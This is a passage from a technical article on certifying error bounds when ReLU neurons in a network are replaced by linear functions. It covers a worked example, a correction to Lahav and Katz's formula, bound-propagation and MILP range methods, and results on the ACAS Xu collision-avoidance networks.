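A = 0.1 + 0.2 + 0.25 = 0.55 and B = 0 + 0 + 0.25 = 0.25.

At the output,

A = 0.1 + 0.25 = 0.35 and B = 0.4 + 0.55 = 0.95.

The certified deviation is now [−0.35, 0.95].

To find the true deviation, substitute the line into q̄₂, which becomes (x + 0.9) + (0.25 − 0.5x) = 0.5x + 1.15. This is positive for every x in the domain, so

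ȳ = ReLU(x + 0.9) − (0.5x + 1.15).

Below x = −0.9 the first term is 0 and ȳ = −0.5x − 1.15. Above it, ȳ = 0.5x − 0.25. Subtracting the original output gives:

| x | Deviation ȳ − y | Value at the left end | Value at the right end |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 to −0.9 | −1.5x − 1.15 | 0.35 | 0.2 |
| −0.9 to 0 | −0.5x − 0.25 | 0.2 | −0.25 |
| 0 to 0.8 | 0.5x − 0.25 | −0.25 | 0.15 |
| 0.8 to 1 | 3.5x − 2.65 | 0.15 | 0.85 |

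The true deviation ranges over [−0.25, 0.85], so each certified limit is 0.1 too loose. Folding can now remove the whole first hidden layer, leaving two neurons with pre-activations x + 0.9 and 0.5x + 1.15. Replacing their ReLUs too would require knowing the ranges of q₁ and q₂ in the original network.

### The mistake in the published line case

For a sloped line, Lahav and Katz give the errors as f(A) + ε and f(B) + ε, whereas the table above gives aA + ε and aB + ε. Since f(x) = ax + b, their formulas add the intercept b to both limits.

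The extra term comes from a step that they justify by the linearity of f. They need a lower limit on f(z − A) and use f(z) − f(A). But a line with an intercept doesn't satisfy f(z − A) = f(z) − f(A). The correct equation is

f(z − A) = f(z) − aA = f(z) − f(A) + b.

If the intercept b is positive, f(z) − f(A) is too low by b, so it is still a valid lower limit. The same holds on the upper side, so the printed errors are valid but larger than necessary. The best line's intercept is always positive because it equals the local error, so limits calculated with that line and the printed formula are still correct.

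However, they can be much too large. For the best line, the printed lower error is aA + 2ε, which counts the local error twice. In the small network, this formula gives h₃ an error of 0.5 in each direction instead of 0.25. For q₂, A is then 0.1 + 0.2 + 0.5 = 0.8 and B is 0.5. The output has A = 0.1 + 0.5 = 0.6 and B = 0.4 + 0.8 = 1.2, so the certified deviation widens from [−0.35, 0.95] to [−0.6, 1.2].

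If b is negative, the printed formula can give a limit smaller than the actual error. This happens for f(z) = 0.5z − 0.25 on the range [−1, 1] with no incoming error. At z = −1, the line gives −0.75 and the ReLU gives 0. At z = 1, the line gives 0.25 and the ReLU gives 1. The gap is 0.75 at both ends and 0.25 at z = 0, so ε = 0.75. The printed formula gives a limit of f(0) + ε = −0.25 + 0.75 = 0.5, but the neuron's output can be too low by 0.75.

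The appendix's conditions allow any line with a positive slope, including this one, so the proof fails as written. Using aA and aB fixes the proof. In the slides for their talk, Lahav and Katz list a tighter analytical error bound as future work. This correction provides one for the best line, with no extra computation.

### Adding errors and multiplying them

Lemma 1 in the main text of the 2021 paper summarises the argument. If earlier replacements cause an error of up to e_in at a neuron's input, and replacing the neuron itself causes an error of up to e_v, the lemma bounds the error at the neuron's output by e_in + e_v.

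The equation for a linear replacement gives e_v + a·e_in when the slope a is not negative. The lemma therefore holds for slopes from 0 to 1, which covers the zero function, the identity and every best line. It can fail for steeper lines. On the range [−1, 1], the line 2z has a local error of 2, reached at z = −1. If an incoming error of 0.1 lowers the pre-activation from −1 to −1.1, the line outputs −2.2 while the original neuron outputs 0. The error is then 2.2, which exceeds the lemma's bound of 2 + 0.1. The appendix requires only a positive slope, so its condition allows this line, even though it would be a poor choice for approximating a ReLU.

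Lahav and Katz conclude from the lemma that removing neurons one after another doesn't compound the error, because each removal only adds its own error. This is true between the input and output of a single neuron, but the weights still multiply the errors from one layer to the next. In the small network with the identity and zero replacements, the local errors add up to 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.3, but the true deviation reaches 0.6, so adding the local errors would give a false bound. The calculation in Appendix B does include the weights.

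Over many layers, this multiplication matters more than the addition. The aircraft networks have six sets of weights between the first hidden layer and the outputs. Suppose the absolute values of every neuron's incoming weights add up to 3. If each first-layer output has an error of 0.001 in both directions, and all later neurons keep their ReLUs, the certified error triples six times and reaches 0.729 at the output. If the absolute weights add up to 0.5 instead, the same error shrinks to about 0.000016.

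### The whole rule as one sum

Substituting each layer's errors into the next shows how much every replacement contributes to the final limit. To keep the formula short, let E be the larger of a neuron's lower and upper errors. The layer-by-layer rule then implies

E ≤ ε + a·Σ |wₖ|Eₖ,

where a kept ReLU has ε = 0 and counts as slope 1. Each Eₖ on the right has a limit of the same form, one layer further back. Repeating the substitution until it reaches the inputs, where the error is 0, leaves

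|ȳ − y| ≤ Σ S_v·ε_v,

with one term for each replaced neuron v. The number S_v measures how strongly an error at v can affect the output. To calculate it, follow every path from v to the output, multiply the absolute weights along the path and the slopes of the neurons it passes through, and add up the products. A path through a neuron that zero has replaced contributes nothing.

Schwartz and colleagues prove a bound of this form for networks with more general activation functions. They use the steepest slope of the original activation function over its range instead of the replacement's slope.

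In the small network, an error at z₁ reaches the output through q₁ and q₂, with products 1 × 1 and 1 × 1, so S₁ = 2. For z₂ the products are 2 × 1 and 1 × 1, so S₂ = 3. An error at z₃ has a single path, so S₃ = 1. The first two replacements can change the output by at most 2 × 0.1 + 3 × 0.2 = 0.8 in either direction. Replacing the third neuron with a line adds 1 × 0.25, which raises the limit to 1.05.

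These limits are looser than [−0.1, 0.7] and [−0.35, 0.95] because they ignore signs. Keeping the sign of each product recovers the exact result of the layer-by-layer rule:

| Path | Product of the weights | Signed local error | Contribution to ȳ − y |
|---|---|---|---|
| z₁ → q₁ → y | 1 | −0.1 to 0 | −0.1 to 0 |
| z₁ → q₂ → y | −1 | −0.1 to 0 | 0 to 0.1 |
| z₂ → q₁ → y | −2 | −0.2 to 0 | 0 to 0.4 |
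| z₂ → q₂ → y | −1 | −0.2 to 0 | 0 to 0.2 |
| z₃ → q₂ → y | −1 | −0.25 to 0.25 | −0.25 to 0.25 |
| Total | | | −0.35 to 0.95 |

The signs of the products shift the certified interval up or down but don't change its width. Each path adds to the width the absolute value of its product times the width of the local error. Here the paths add 0.1, 0.1, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.5, for a total of 1.3, the width of [−0.35, 0.95].

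Listing paths is only practical for tiny networks. In one of the aircraft networks, a neuron in the first hidden layer has 50⁵, or 312.5 million, paths to each output. The layer-by-layer rule gets the same total by adding up the errors at each neuron before passing them on. It uses each of the network's 13,000 weights at most twice, once for A and once for B. Once the ranges are known, calculating the bound takes about as much work as running the network on two inputs.

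Coarser versions of the sum save little computation and can give a much looser bound. *When Neurons Fail* (2017) bounds the output error when some neurons in a network fail, and its proof also carries the error forward one layer at a time. But it multiplies by the largest weight in each layer, whereas the layer-by-layer rule uses each connection's own weight. In the small network with the first two replacements, the largest weight into q₁ or q₂ is 2. Using that weight for every connection gives q₁ and q₂ an error bound of 2 × (0.1 + 0.2) = 0.6 each, and raises the output's error bound from 0.8 to 1.2.

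Another shortcut is to keep only the largest error in each layer. In the small network, the largest first-layer error is 0.2, the absolute weights into q₁ and into q₂ each add up to 3, and the absolute weights into y add up to 2, so this shortcut also gives 0.2 × 3 × 2 = 1.2. It treats all three first-layer outputs as if they had an error of 0.2, although h₁ has an error of only 0.1 and h₃ has none. *Mixed precision accumulation for neural network inference* (El arar, Filip and colleagues, 2025) tracks rounding errors separately for each neuron because a single number for a whole layer doesn't show which neurons are responsible.

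## Finding the range of each neuron's input

The layer-by-layer rule needs a proven range [l, u] for every neuron that loses its ReLU. If the range is wider than necessary, the certified bound is still correct but looser, and a stable neuron may appear to switch on and off. Running the network on sample inputs is not enough to find the range, because the samples can miss extreme values, and a range that is too narrow can make the bound false.

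In the first hidden layer, the exact range is easy to find because each pre-activation is a weighted sum of the inputs, which vary independently within a box. The lowest value comes from setting every input with a positive weight to its lower limit and every input with a negative weight to its upper limit. Deeper layers are harder because the values they receive all depend on the same inputs. Zhong and colleagues show that deciding whether a neuron is stable is NP-hard, so no known algorithm does it quickly for every network. Among the available methods, those that give tighter ranges generally take longer to run.

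### Interval arithmetic

The fastest method ignores the dependence and treats the outputs of a layer as if they could vary independently. In the small network from the previous section, x lies between −1 and 1, so h₁ lies in [0, 1.9], h₂ in [0, 0.2] and h₃ in [0, 1]. For the second layer, this gives

q₁ = h₁ − 2h₂, between 0 − 0.4 = −0.4 and 1.9 − 0 = 1.9,

q₂ = h₁ + h₂ + h₃, between 0 and 3.1.

The input q₁ cannot reach −0.4, because h₁ would have to be 0 while h₂ is 0.2, and h₁ is 0 only when x is at most −0.9, while h₂ is 0.2 only when x is 1. By the formulas in the previous section, the true range of q₁ is [0, 1.7], so this neuron is always on, but interval arithmetic fails to show it. The true range of q₂ is [0.9, 2.1]. Its interval lower limit of 0 is also too low, but it still proves that the neuron is always on.

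Interval arithmetic multiplies each weight by the lower and upper limits of its input, about 25,000 multiplications for the hidden layers of one of the aircraft networks. Its overestimate of the ranges' widths tends to grow with depth, since each layer starts from ranges that are already too wide.

### Linear bounds carried through the layers

A tighter method keeps track of how each neuron depends on the inputs. Fast-Lin, the algorithm of Weng and colleagues, encloses every switching ReLU between two parallel lines of slope u/(u − l). In the example, the lines for the first two neurons are

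0.95(x + 0.9) ≤ h₁ ≤ 0.95(x + 1),

0.1(x − 0.8) ≤ h₂ ≤ 0.1(x + 1).

To bound q₁ from below, take the lower line for h₁, which has a positive weight, and the upper line for h₂, which has a negative one:

q₁ ≥ 0.95(x + 0.9) − 0.2(x + 1) = 0.75x + 0.655.

This lower bound is smallest at x = −1, where it equals −0.095. Swapping the lines gives q₁ ≤ 0.75x + 1.11, which is at most 1.86. The new range, [−0.095, 1.86], is tighter than the interval range because the x terms partly cancel before we substitute the worst-case value of x.

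In a deeper network, the algorithm substitutes lines for the neurons of the previous layer, then for those of the layer before, and so on until only the inputs are left. It needs the ranges of all earlier layers to draw the lines, so it works forward one layer at a time and substitutes backward from each. This takes roughly 1.3 million multiplications for the hidden layers of an aircraft network, about 50 times as many as interval arithmetic. It still runs in a fraction of a second on an ordinary computer.

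Interval arithmetic sometimes gives tighter limits than Fast-Lin. Fast-Lin's lower line falls below 0 when z is negative, although a ReLU never outputs a negative number. For the sum h₁ + h₂, Fast-Lin gives a lower limit of −0.275 and interval arithmetic gives 0. Both limits are valid, so a program can compute both and keep the tighter one.

The lower line can have a different slope from the upper one. Any line az with a between 0 and 1 lies on or below the ReLU, and α-CROWN, a successor to Fast-Lin, searches for the slopes that give the tightest bounds. With a slope of 0.2 for the lower line of h₁, the lower bound on q₁ becomes 0.2(x + 0.9) − 0.2(x + 1), which is −0.02 for every x. A slope of 0.475 for the lower line of h₂ gives an upper bound on q₁ of 1.71.

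Finding better slopes takes longer and often proves few additional neurons stable. Zhong and colleagues compared α-CROWN with CROWN, which chooses its slopes by a fixed rule, on networks that classify images. In a fully connected network with 1,536 ReLU neurons, removing the neurons that CROWN proved stable left about 992 and took 0.14 seconds. With α-CROWN, about 901 were left after 3.1 seconds. In a convolutional network with 62,464 neurons, α-CROWN took longer but only reduced the number left from 6,495 to about 6,452. On the largest network, with 286,820 neurons, α-CROWN ran out of memory, while CROWN finished in 3.5 seconds.

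### Mixed-integer programming

Linear bounds still miss the fact that q₁ is always on. Proving it requires considering the on and off states of a neuron separately, which a mixed-integer linear program (MILP) does with a switch variable that can only be 0 or 1. In the formulation of Serra, Yu and colleagues, in *Scaling Up Exact Neural Network Compression by ReLU Stability* (2021), the constraints for h₁ are

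h₁ − n₁ = x + 0.9, 0 ≤ h₁ ≤ 1.9s₁, 0 ≤ n₁ ≤ 0.1(1 − s₁), s₁ = 0 or 1.

When s₁ is 1, n₁ must be 0 and h₁ equals the pre-activation. When s₁ is 0, h₁ must be 0 and the pre-activation equals −n₁, which is negative or 0. The constants 1.9 and 0.1 come from the range of z₁, so the solver needs rough ranges before it can find exact ones. Interval arithmetic can supply the rough ranges.

After writing such constraints for every earlier neuron, the solver minimises the pre-activation in one query to find l and maximises it in another to find u. It starts by letting the switches take any value between 0 and 1, which makes the problem easy but can put the minimum too low. For q₁, this first step gives −0.02, the same limit as the best slopes. The solver then tries both values of a switch:

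- If s₂ = 0, then h₂ = 0, so q₁ = h₁, which is at least 0.
- If s₂ = 1, then x is at least 0.8 and h₂ = x − 0.8. Since h₁ is at least x + 0.9, q₁ is at least 2.5 − x, which is at least 1.5.

The two cases cover every input, so l = 0 is a valid lower limit, and it is exact because q₁ equals 0 at x = −1.

In a large network, the number of cases can grow exponentially with the number of switching neurons. Lahav and Katz therefore stop each query after a short time, such as ten seconds. An aircraft network with 300 hidden neurons needs 600 queries, which take at most 100 minutes even if they run one after another.

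A query that runs out of time still gives a usable limit, because the solver has a proven limit from the start and only tightens it as it works. If it stops after the first step in the example, it returns −0.02, which is slightly too low but safe. The user has to take this proven limit, not the best solution found so far. For instance, the solver may have found x = 1, where q₁ = 1.5, before it stops, but 1.5 is not a lower limit on q₁.

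### Replacing the second hidden layer of the example

With all three first-layer neurons already replaced, exact ranges make it possible to remove the two remaining ReLUs as well. Both q₁ and q₂ are always on in the original network, so replacing them with the identity adds no local error. The certified deviation stays at [−0.35, 0.95]. The simplified network has q̄₁ = x + 0.9 and q̄₂ = 0.5x + 1.15, and therefore

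ȳ = q̄₁ − q̄₂ = 0.5x − 0.25.

Folding removes all five hidden neurons and leaves a single line. The true deviation still ranges over [−0.25, 0.85].

A looser range for q₁ would have given the same line but a worse certificate, because the identity's local error is −l. The rule adds this error to the lower error of q₁, which reaches the output with weight 1.

| Method | Range of q₁ | Range of q₂ | Identity's local error at q₁ | Certified deviation |
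|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interval arithmetic | [−0.4, 1.9] | [0, 3.1] | 0.4 | [−0.75, 0.95] |
| Fast-Lin | [−0.095, 1.86] | [0.225, 2.1] | 0.095 | [−0.445, 0.95] |
| Linear bounds with the best slopes | [−0.02, 1.71] | [0.9, 2.1] | 0.02 | [−0.37, 0.95] |
| MILP, run to the end | [0, 1.7] | [0.9, 2.1] | 0 | [−0.35, 0.95] |

In the simplified network, q̄₁ falls to −0.1 at x = −1, so it is no longer always on. This doesn't affect the certificate, for the reason given in the previous section.

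### Stable neurons in trained networks

If every replaced neuron is stable and is replaced by the function it already computes, all the local errors are 0, so the certified deviation is also 0. How much of the network can be removed this way depends on the number of stable neurons, which varies greatly with the training and the input domain.

Gokulanathan and colleagues found few neurons that were always off in the aircraft networks over the whole input domain. They ran each of the 45 networks on 20,000 random inputs and kept as candidates the 1,069 neurons, out of 13,500, that always output 0. They then gave the verification engine Marabou up to four hours per candidate. It proved that 535 could be removed, found inputs that activate 15, and ran out of time on 519. They removed about 4% of all neurons, and 29 of 300 in the network where they removed the most. A yes-or-no query that runs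 out of time gives no information, unlike a MILP query for a range, so the 519 undecided neurons stayed in.

The 535 proofs also don't quite show that the neurons' outputs are always 0. Marabou couldn't test directly whether an output differs from 0, so Gokulanathan and colleagues used it to prove that each output stays below 0.01. They report that other cut-offs gave almost the same set of neurons, which suggests that most of these neurons are always off. A strict certificate would still have to include a local error of 0.01 for each neuron and carry it through the layers.

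Serra and colleagues find stable neurons without computing ranges. A neuron is unstable if one input turns it on and another turns it off. They first run the training data through the network, which shows that many neurons are unstable. For the rest, a single MILP searches for an input that puts as many neurons as possible into a state not yet seen. Each input it finds identifies more unstable neurons, and once the solver proves that no such input is left, all the remaining neurons are stable. On CIFAR-10 image classifiers, the median speed-up was 183 times over Serra's 2020 method, which solved separate problems for each neuron. But the search doesn't give l and u, so replacing unstable neurons with best lines still requires computing their ranges.

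Serra and colleagues could remove almost nothing from networks trained normally. Adding ℓ1 regularisation, a penalty on the total size of the weights, made many more neurons stable. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, they could then remove about 20% of the neurons and 40% of the connections from sufficiently large networks that were as accurate as those trained without the penalty. On CIFAR-10, they removed up to 56% of the connections. Pruning by weight size at the same ratio would have kept 18% of the connections that the exact method removed.

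They also tried skipping the proof and treating every neuron that never switched on for the training data as stable. About 1% of these neurons did switch on for the test data (1.16% on MNIST and 0.60% on CIFAR-10). This error rate may be acceptable for a photo classifier, but the shortcut gives no guarantee for inputs outside the two data sets.

Zhong and colleagues report much larger reductions, by a factor of 10.6 on average and 95 at best. However, each reduced network is valid only for one image and slightly altered versions of it, a far smaller domain than the set of all images. A smaller domain narrows the ranges and stabilises neurons. Lahav and Katz use this effect by dividing the domain into many parts. Zhong and colleagues use each reduced network only to speed up a proof about its image, and it would be of little use as a classifier.

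With a similar aim, Boyer, Rambour and colleagues (2026), in *Fast SDP certification of neural networks*, remove always-on neurons from the optimisation problem used to prove robustness, not from the network. This cut the running time of their own method by more than 60% when always-on neurons outnumbered switching ones by more than 1.5 to 1. The substitution is exact for the network, but it creates products between distant layers that the optimisation problem can only bound, so the proof can be weaker. On a small network, their method certified fewer images.

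Checking the signs of the weights takes much less computation. Dobler and Lemmerich (2025), in *Linearity-based neural network compression*, point out that a neuron beyond the first hidden layer is always on if its weights and bias are all non-negative, because its inputs are ReLU outputs, which are never negative. In the example, q₂ passes this test. Interval arithmetic also identifies every such neuron, since it gives them a lower limit of 0 or more.

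The test is also hard to pass. Dobler and Lemmerich checked 61 trained classifiers and found 18 neurons whose weights and bias were all positive. All 18 were in the first hidden layer, where the inputs can be negative, so none was provably always on. Neurons in the second hidden layer of these networks are unlikely to pass because each has 64 incoming weights and a bias. If the signs were independent coin flips, all 65 would be positive with a probability of one in 2⁶⁵.

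Dobler and Lemmerich therefore turned to neurons that are on for most of the data and folded them as if they were linear. They call the result lossless for most of their models, even at a quarter of the original size, meaning that test accuracy did not change. Some models lost up to 50 percentage points. With proven input ranges, the layer-by-layer rule could bound the error of each such replacement, although the local error could be large for neurons that are often off.

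### Which network the ranges describe

A certified bound compares two particular networks, and the ranges must come from the reference network. The simplest way to ensure this is to compute all ranges in the original network, choose all the replacements, and then run the rule once.

Another way is to work in steps. The user replaces some neurons, computes new ranges in the resulting network, and then replaces more. Let N₀ be the original network, N₁ the network after the first step and N₂ the network after the second. For every input,

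N₂ − N₀ = (N₂ − N₁) + (N₁ − N₀).

The rule bounds each bracket separately, using the ranges of N₁ for the first and those of N₀ for the second, and the sum of the two is a valid bound. Working in steps requires computing ranges more than once, but later MILP queries have fewer switches. A step that replaces only stable neurons with the functions they already compute adds nothing to the total.

Mixing the two methods can give a false bound. In a version of the small network whose only output is ReLU(q₁), replacing the first neuron with zero gives q̄₁ = −2h₂, which is never positive, so the output neuron is always off. Replacing the output neuron with zero too then changes nothing, so its local error over the new range is 0. If the user enters that 0 into a single run of the rule, the certified deviation from the original is also 0, because the rule leaves out the incoming error of a neuron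 replaced by zero. But at x = 0.8 the original network outputs 1.7 and the simplified one outputs 0.

Both correct methods avoid this error. When the replacements are made in steps, the first has a certified deviation of [−1.9, 0] and the second adds nothing. With the original ranges, replacing q₁ by zero has a local error of 1.7, so the certified deviation is [−1.7, 0], which is exact here.

Lahav and Katz don't discuss recomputing the ranges between replacements, and a single run of the rule doesn't need it. Replacing a forward-redundant neuron, however, leaves the output unchanged but alters hidden layers between the neuron and the output, so ranges computed earlier for those layers may no longer be valid. To count that replacement as adding no error, the user has to treat the new network as the reference for everything that follows and compute new ranges for the altered layers.

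### Inputs outside the domain

All these ranges hold only for inputs in the domain. At x = 1.5, outside the example's domain, the original network outputs −2.1 and the line 0.5x − 0.25 gives 0.5. The deviation is 2.6, far above the certified limit of 0.95. A system that uses a simplified network therefore has to check whether each input is in the domain and, if it isn't, do something safe, such as running the original network.

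The domain can be a box with extra constraints. In one experiment, Serra and colleagues required the brightness values of an MNIST image to add up to between 15 and 320, the range observed in the data, rather than between 0 and 784. The search for stable neurons was faster in 69.6% of the runs that finished in time, and its typical running time across those runs fell by 17.7%. A narrower domain can also make more neurons stable, but it requires a stricter check on the inputs when the network is in use.

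### Errors in the solver and in the arithmetic

Verification engines are large programs, and researchers have found bugs and numerical errors in them that can lead to false proofs. One remedy is to have the engine output its proof so that a much simpler program can check it.

Marabou can do this. Suppose it has to prove that no input gives q₁ ≤ −0.01. It splits the problem into the same two cases as the MILP solver, and in each case the equation q₁ − h₁ + 2h₂ = 0 leads to a contradiction:

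- If the second neuron is off, then h₂ = 0 and h₁ ≥ 0, so the left side is at most −0.01 and can't equal 0.
- If it is on, then h₁ ≥ x + 0.9 and h₂ = x − 0.8, so the left side is at most x − 2.51. This is at most −1.51, because x is at most 1.

In general, the recorded proof is a tree of such cases. Each leaf has a list of multipliers that combine the network's equations into a contradiction. Finding the multipliers can take a long search, but checking them takes only multiplication and addition.

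The checker could still contain a bug. In 2025, Desmartin, Isac and colleagues, in *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification in Imandra*, wrote a checker in a language that also supports proofs about programs. They proved that whenever the checker accepts a proof, the query has no solution. The checker also uses exact arithmetic, which avoids rounding errors. They tested it on 456 proofs about two small networks, a vehicle collision predictor with 137 ReLU neurons and a robot controller with 32, and it accepted all of them. Checking a proof took about 25 seconds on average, while Marabou took between five and six seconds to find one. They left out proofs larger than five megabytes and switched off some of Marabou's optimisations, so larger networks may be considerably harder.

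This work covers Marabou's proofs that a neuron is stable, but not the ranges that Lahav and Katz compute with Gurobi, a commercial MILP solver. A user could check one of those ranges by querying Marabou for an input that puts the neuron's pre-activation outside it, then checking the proof that no such input exists. This would take two more queries for each replaced neuron.

Computed ranges can also be slightly too narrow, because computers round numbers and optimisation solvers accept solutions that violate the constraints by a small tolerance. For example, a lower limit computed as 0 might really be −0.000001. For zero, the identity and every best line, the resulting mistake is small at first, because extending a range by δ at either end raises the local error by at most δ, but later weights can magnify it. To prevent this, the user can widen every range by more than the largest possible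 numerical error before calculating local errors, and round every limit outward in the layer-by-layer rule.

Even with perfect ranges, the certificate applies to the two networks only in exact arithmetic. On a real device, both networks round their intermediate results, and folding changes the weights and the order of the additions, so even a simplification that is error-free in exact arithmetic can change the last few digits of an output. A guarantee for the device must add a bound on each network's rounding error to the certified deviation. The same layer-by-layer method can compute these bounds if it treats the rounding at each neuron as another local error.

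## What the experiments on aircraft collision avoidance networks found

Lahav and Katz tested their method on ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. They could remove less than 5% of the neurons when simplifying over the whole input domain. Allowing larger local errors raised the certified error bound far faster than the number of neurons removed. They also split one network's input domain into 32,768 boxes and simplified a separate copy for each box. This removed over 80% of the neurons on average, but they reported no error bounds for those copies.

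### What the networks compute

ACAS Xu advises one aircraft on how to avoid another, called the intruder. Each of its networks receives five numbers: the distance to the intruder, the direction to the intruder, the intruder's heading, and the speeds of the two aircraft. The network outputs a score for each of five advisories: clear of conflict, a weak left or right turn (1.5 degrees per second), and a strong left or right turn (3 degrees per second). The lowest score marks the best advisory, as Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) explain in *Reluplex*.

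Two further inputs take only a few values, so each combination has its own network. MathWorks' *Explore ACAS Xu Neural Networks* lists nine values for the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation and five for the previous advisory, which makes 45 networks.

The networks replace a table of scores computed in advance. *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen, 2018) reports that the table held 600 million numbers and took up more than 2 GB, which is too much for certified avionics, while anything below 120 MB would be small enough. Each network has 13,000 weights and 305 biases. At four bytes per number, all 45 networks take up about 2.4 MB, well below that limit. Simplifying them further would mainly save computing time or make verification easier.

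### Results over the whole domain

Lahav and Katz run the quick tests first. They use Gurobi to compute the neurons' ranges and remove every neuron that the ranges prove stable. They then run the network on random inputs to rule out neurons that switch, and use Marabou to check the remaining candidates. Finally, they replace switching neurons with best lines.

The table gives the results for all 45 networks. Each row includes the stable neurons from the rows above it. The last three rows are alternatives with different limits on the local error.

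| Neurons removed | Share of all neurons | Increase over always-off neurons alone | Bound on output error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always off | 4% | – | 0 |
| Always off or always on | 4.2% | 3.5% | 0 |
| Stable, or best line with local error up to 0.0001 | 4.2% | 5.3% | 0.02 |
| Stable, or best line with local error up to 0.001 | 4.6% | 13.6% | 2.64 |
| Stable, or best line with local error up to 0.01 | 4.9% | 21.5% | 525.1 |

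In a network with 300 hidden neurons, 4% is 12 neurons, and always-on neurons add fewer than one per network. A faster verification engine would not help much, because few neurons are stable over such a large domain. Even if every neuron that Marabou left undecided in Gokulanathan and colleagues' experiments were always off, the share of always-off neurons would rise only to 7.8%.

Allowing the best-fitting lines as replacements raises the share of neurons replaced only slightly, from 4.2% to 4.9% at a limit of 0.01, or about two more neurons per network. The gain is a little over one neuron per network at 0.001 and about one neuron for every five networks at 0.0001. Replacing so few neurons may even make a network larger, because folding adds direct connections.

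### How strongly the bound amplifies the local errors

Two local errors of at most 0.01 each sum to at most 0.02, yet the bound at the output is 525.1. If that figure is an average over the 45 networks, the layer-by-layer rule multiplied each local error by about 25,000 on average, or by more if the local errors were below 0.01. A factor of 5.4 at each of the six sets of weights between the first hidden layer and the output would produce this, since 5.4⁶ is about 25,000.

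The same calculation gives a factor of about 2,200 for the limit of 0.001 and about 900 for 0.0001. The bound therefore grew by more than the number and size of the local errors can explain, probably because the looser limits allow the replacement of neurons with a stronger influence on the output. The threshold test doesn't measure that influence.

Lahav and Katz don't say whether the bounds are averages or maxima across either the networks or the five outputs. If 525.1 is the maximum, it may come from one unusual network with more than two lines. With ten lines, for example, the average factor could be as low as about 5,000.

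The paper describes the bounds as far from tight, so a bound of 525.1 is not evidence that any score changed by hundreds. The published formula for a line mistakenly counts the best line's local error twice, which may explain part of the excess. Best lines are the only source of error in this experiment, and the rule passes errors on in proportion to their size. So if the program uses the printed formula, correcting it would halve all three bounds, to 0.01, 1.32 and about 262.6.

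### Whether the bounds are informative

A bound of 2.64 could be small or large, depending on the scale of the scores, and Lahav and Katz give no units. There are two versions of the networks. MathWorks uses one that outputs the scores directly. The other, which researchers use in a verification competition, outputs normalised values. Multiplying these by 373.95 and adding 7.52 recovers the scores, so a difference of 1 between two normalised outputs is a difference of about 374 between the scores.

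A safety property that *Reluplex* introduced gives a sense of scale. If the intruder is far away and much slower, the score for clear of conflict should stay below a fixed threshold. CAISAR's *Functional properties of ACAS-Xu*, a tutorial for a verification platform, gives the threshold as a score of 1,500, or about 3.991 in normalised units. Suppose that someone has proven this property for the original network and wants a similar one for the simplified network. The certified bound has to be added to the threshold:

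| Reported bound | Guaranteed limit on the score, if the bound is in score units | Guaranteed limit on the score, if the bound is in normalised units |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 1,500.02 | about 1,507 |
| 2.64 | 1,502.64 | about 2,487 |
| 525.1 | 2,025.1 | about 198,000 |

The bound of 525.1 is of little use whether or not it is in score units. The bound of 2.64 is useful only if it is in score units, and the bound of 0.02 is useful either way.

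Choosing between advisories needs more precision than this property does, because the best two scores are often close together. Julian and colleagues report that the scores in their table have a standard deviation of about 17.9. They also tried to compress the table with decision trees, and found that trees of up to 100 MB had a root-mean-square error above 3.0 and changed the best advisory in more than 6% of cases. They considered this enough to affect the system's performance significantly. A guaranteed worst case of 2.64 on that scale would be a good result, but 2.64 in normalised units is 987 on the scale of the scores. (The comparison is rough. In their table the highest score wins, so it may not be the version behind the 45 networks.)

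Lahav and Katz prefer the limit of 0.001, which removes more neurons than 0.0001 and gives a much smaller error bound than 0.01. That choice is reasonable if the bound is in score units. Otherwise, only the strictest limit gives a useful bound, and it removes almost no neurons other than the stable ones.

The amplification also depends on the units. A network that outputs scores directly has the rescaling factor of 373.95 built into its final weights. If the reported bounds are in score units, the amplification factor of 25,000 is about 67 before rescaling, or about 2 for each set of weights.

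### Splitting the domain

A neuron that switches somewhere in the domain may be stable in most parts of it. In the small network from the earlier sections, all three first-layer neurons switch when x ranges from −1 to 1. If we divide this range into four equal parts, no part has more than one switching neuron:

| Part of the domain | Switching neuron | Simplified output | Certified deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
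| −1 to −0.5 | z₁ | x | −0.08 to 0.08 |
| −0.5 to 0 | none | x | 0 |
| 0 to 0.5 | none | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 to 1 | z₂ | 0.78 − 1.2x | −0.18 to 0.18 |

Here the best linear approximation replaces the switching neuron, and the stable neurons keep the function they already compute. The second-layer neurons are always on, so each part of the domain has a single linear formula. The worst certified error is 0.18, compared with 0.95 for one line over the whole domain.

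Lahav and Katz split the range of each of the five ACAS Xu inputs into eight parts by halving it three times, which gives 8⁵ = 32,768 boxes. With the input ranges that MathWorks lists, each box covers about 7,600 feet of distance, 45 degrees of each angle, 137.5 feet per second of the aircraft's own speed and 150 feet per second of the intruder's. In the slides for their talk, Lahav and Katz say they split the domain of one ACAS network, so the results below don't cover all 45 networks.

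Gurobi proved 67.3% of the neurons stable in an average box, compared with about 4% over the whole domain. This figure covers all 32,768 boxes. The remaining steps took much longer, so Lahav and Katz ran them on 50 boxes chosen at random:

| Outcome in the 50 boxes | Average share of neurons |
|---|---|
| Removed: Gurobi proved the neuron stable | 68.5% |
| Removed: Marabou proved the neuron stable | 1.7% |
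| Removed: the advisory stays the same, but the scores may change | 12.3% |
| Total removed | 82.5% |
| Undecided: Marabou ran out of time | 7.2% |

Gurobi's share in the sample is close to the 67.3% for all boxes, so the sample looks typical in this respect. About 21% of the stable neurons, or roughly 44 per box, were always on, so a method that removes only always-off neurons would miss them.

Marabou found few additional stable neurons for the time it needed. After Gurobi and 100,000 random inputs per box, about 5.1% of the neurons, or 15 per box, could still be stable. With a limit of four hours per neuron, checking them could take up to 61 hours per box, or about 229 years of machine time for all the boxes. Marabou identified about five more stable neurons per box, so skipping this step would lose only about 2% of the stable neurons. Other engines may settle some of the undecided cases.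 In the CAISAR tutorial, Marabou failed to prove the threshold property within ten minutes for one ACAS Xu network, while another engine, nnenum, succeeded.

### What guarantee the simplified copies carry

Removing the stable neurons, 70.2% of the total, leaves every score unchanged for inputs in the box. The guarantee for the other 12.3% is weaker, because their test checks only that the network still recommends the same advisory.

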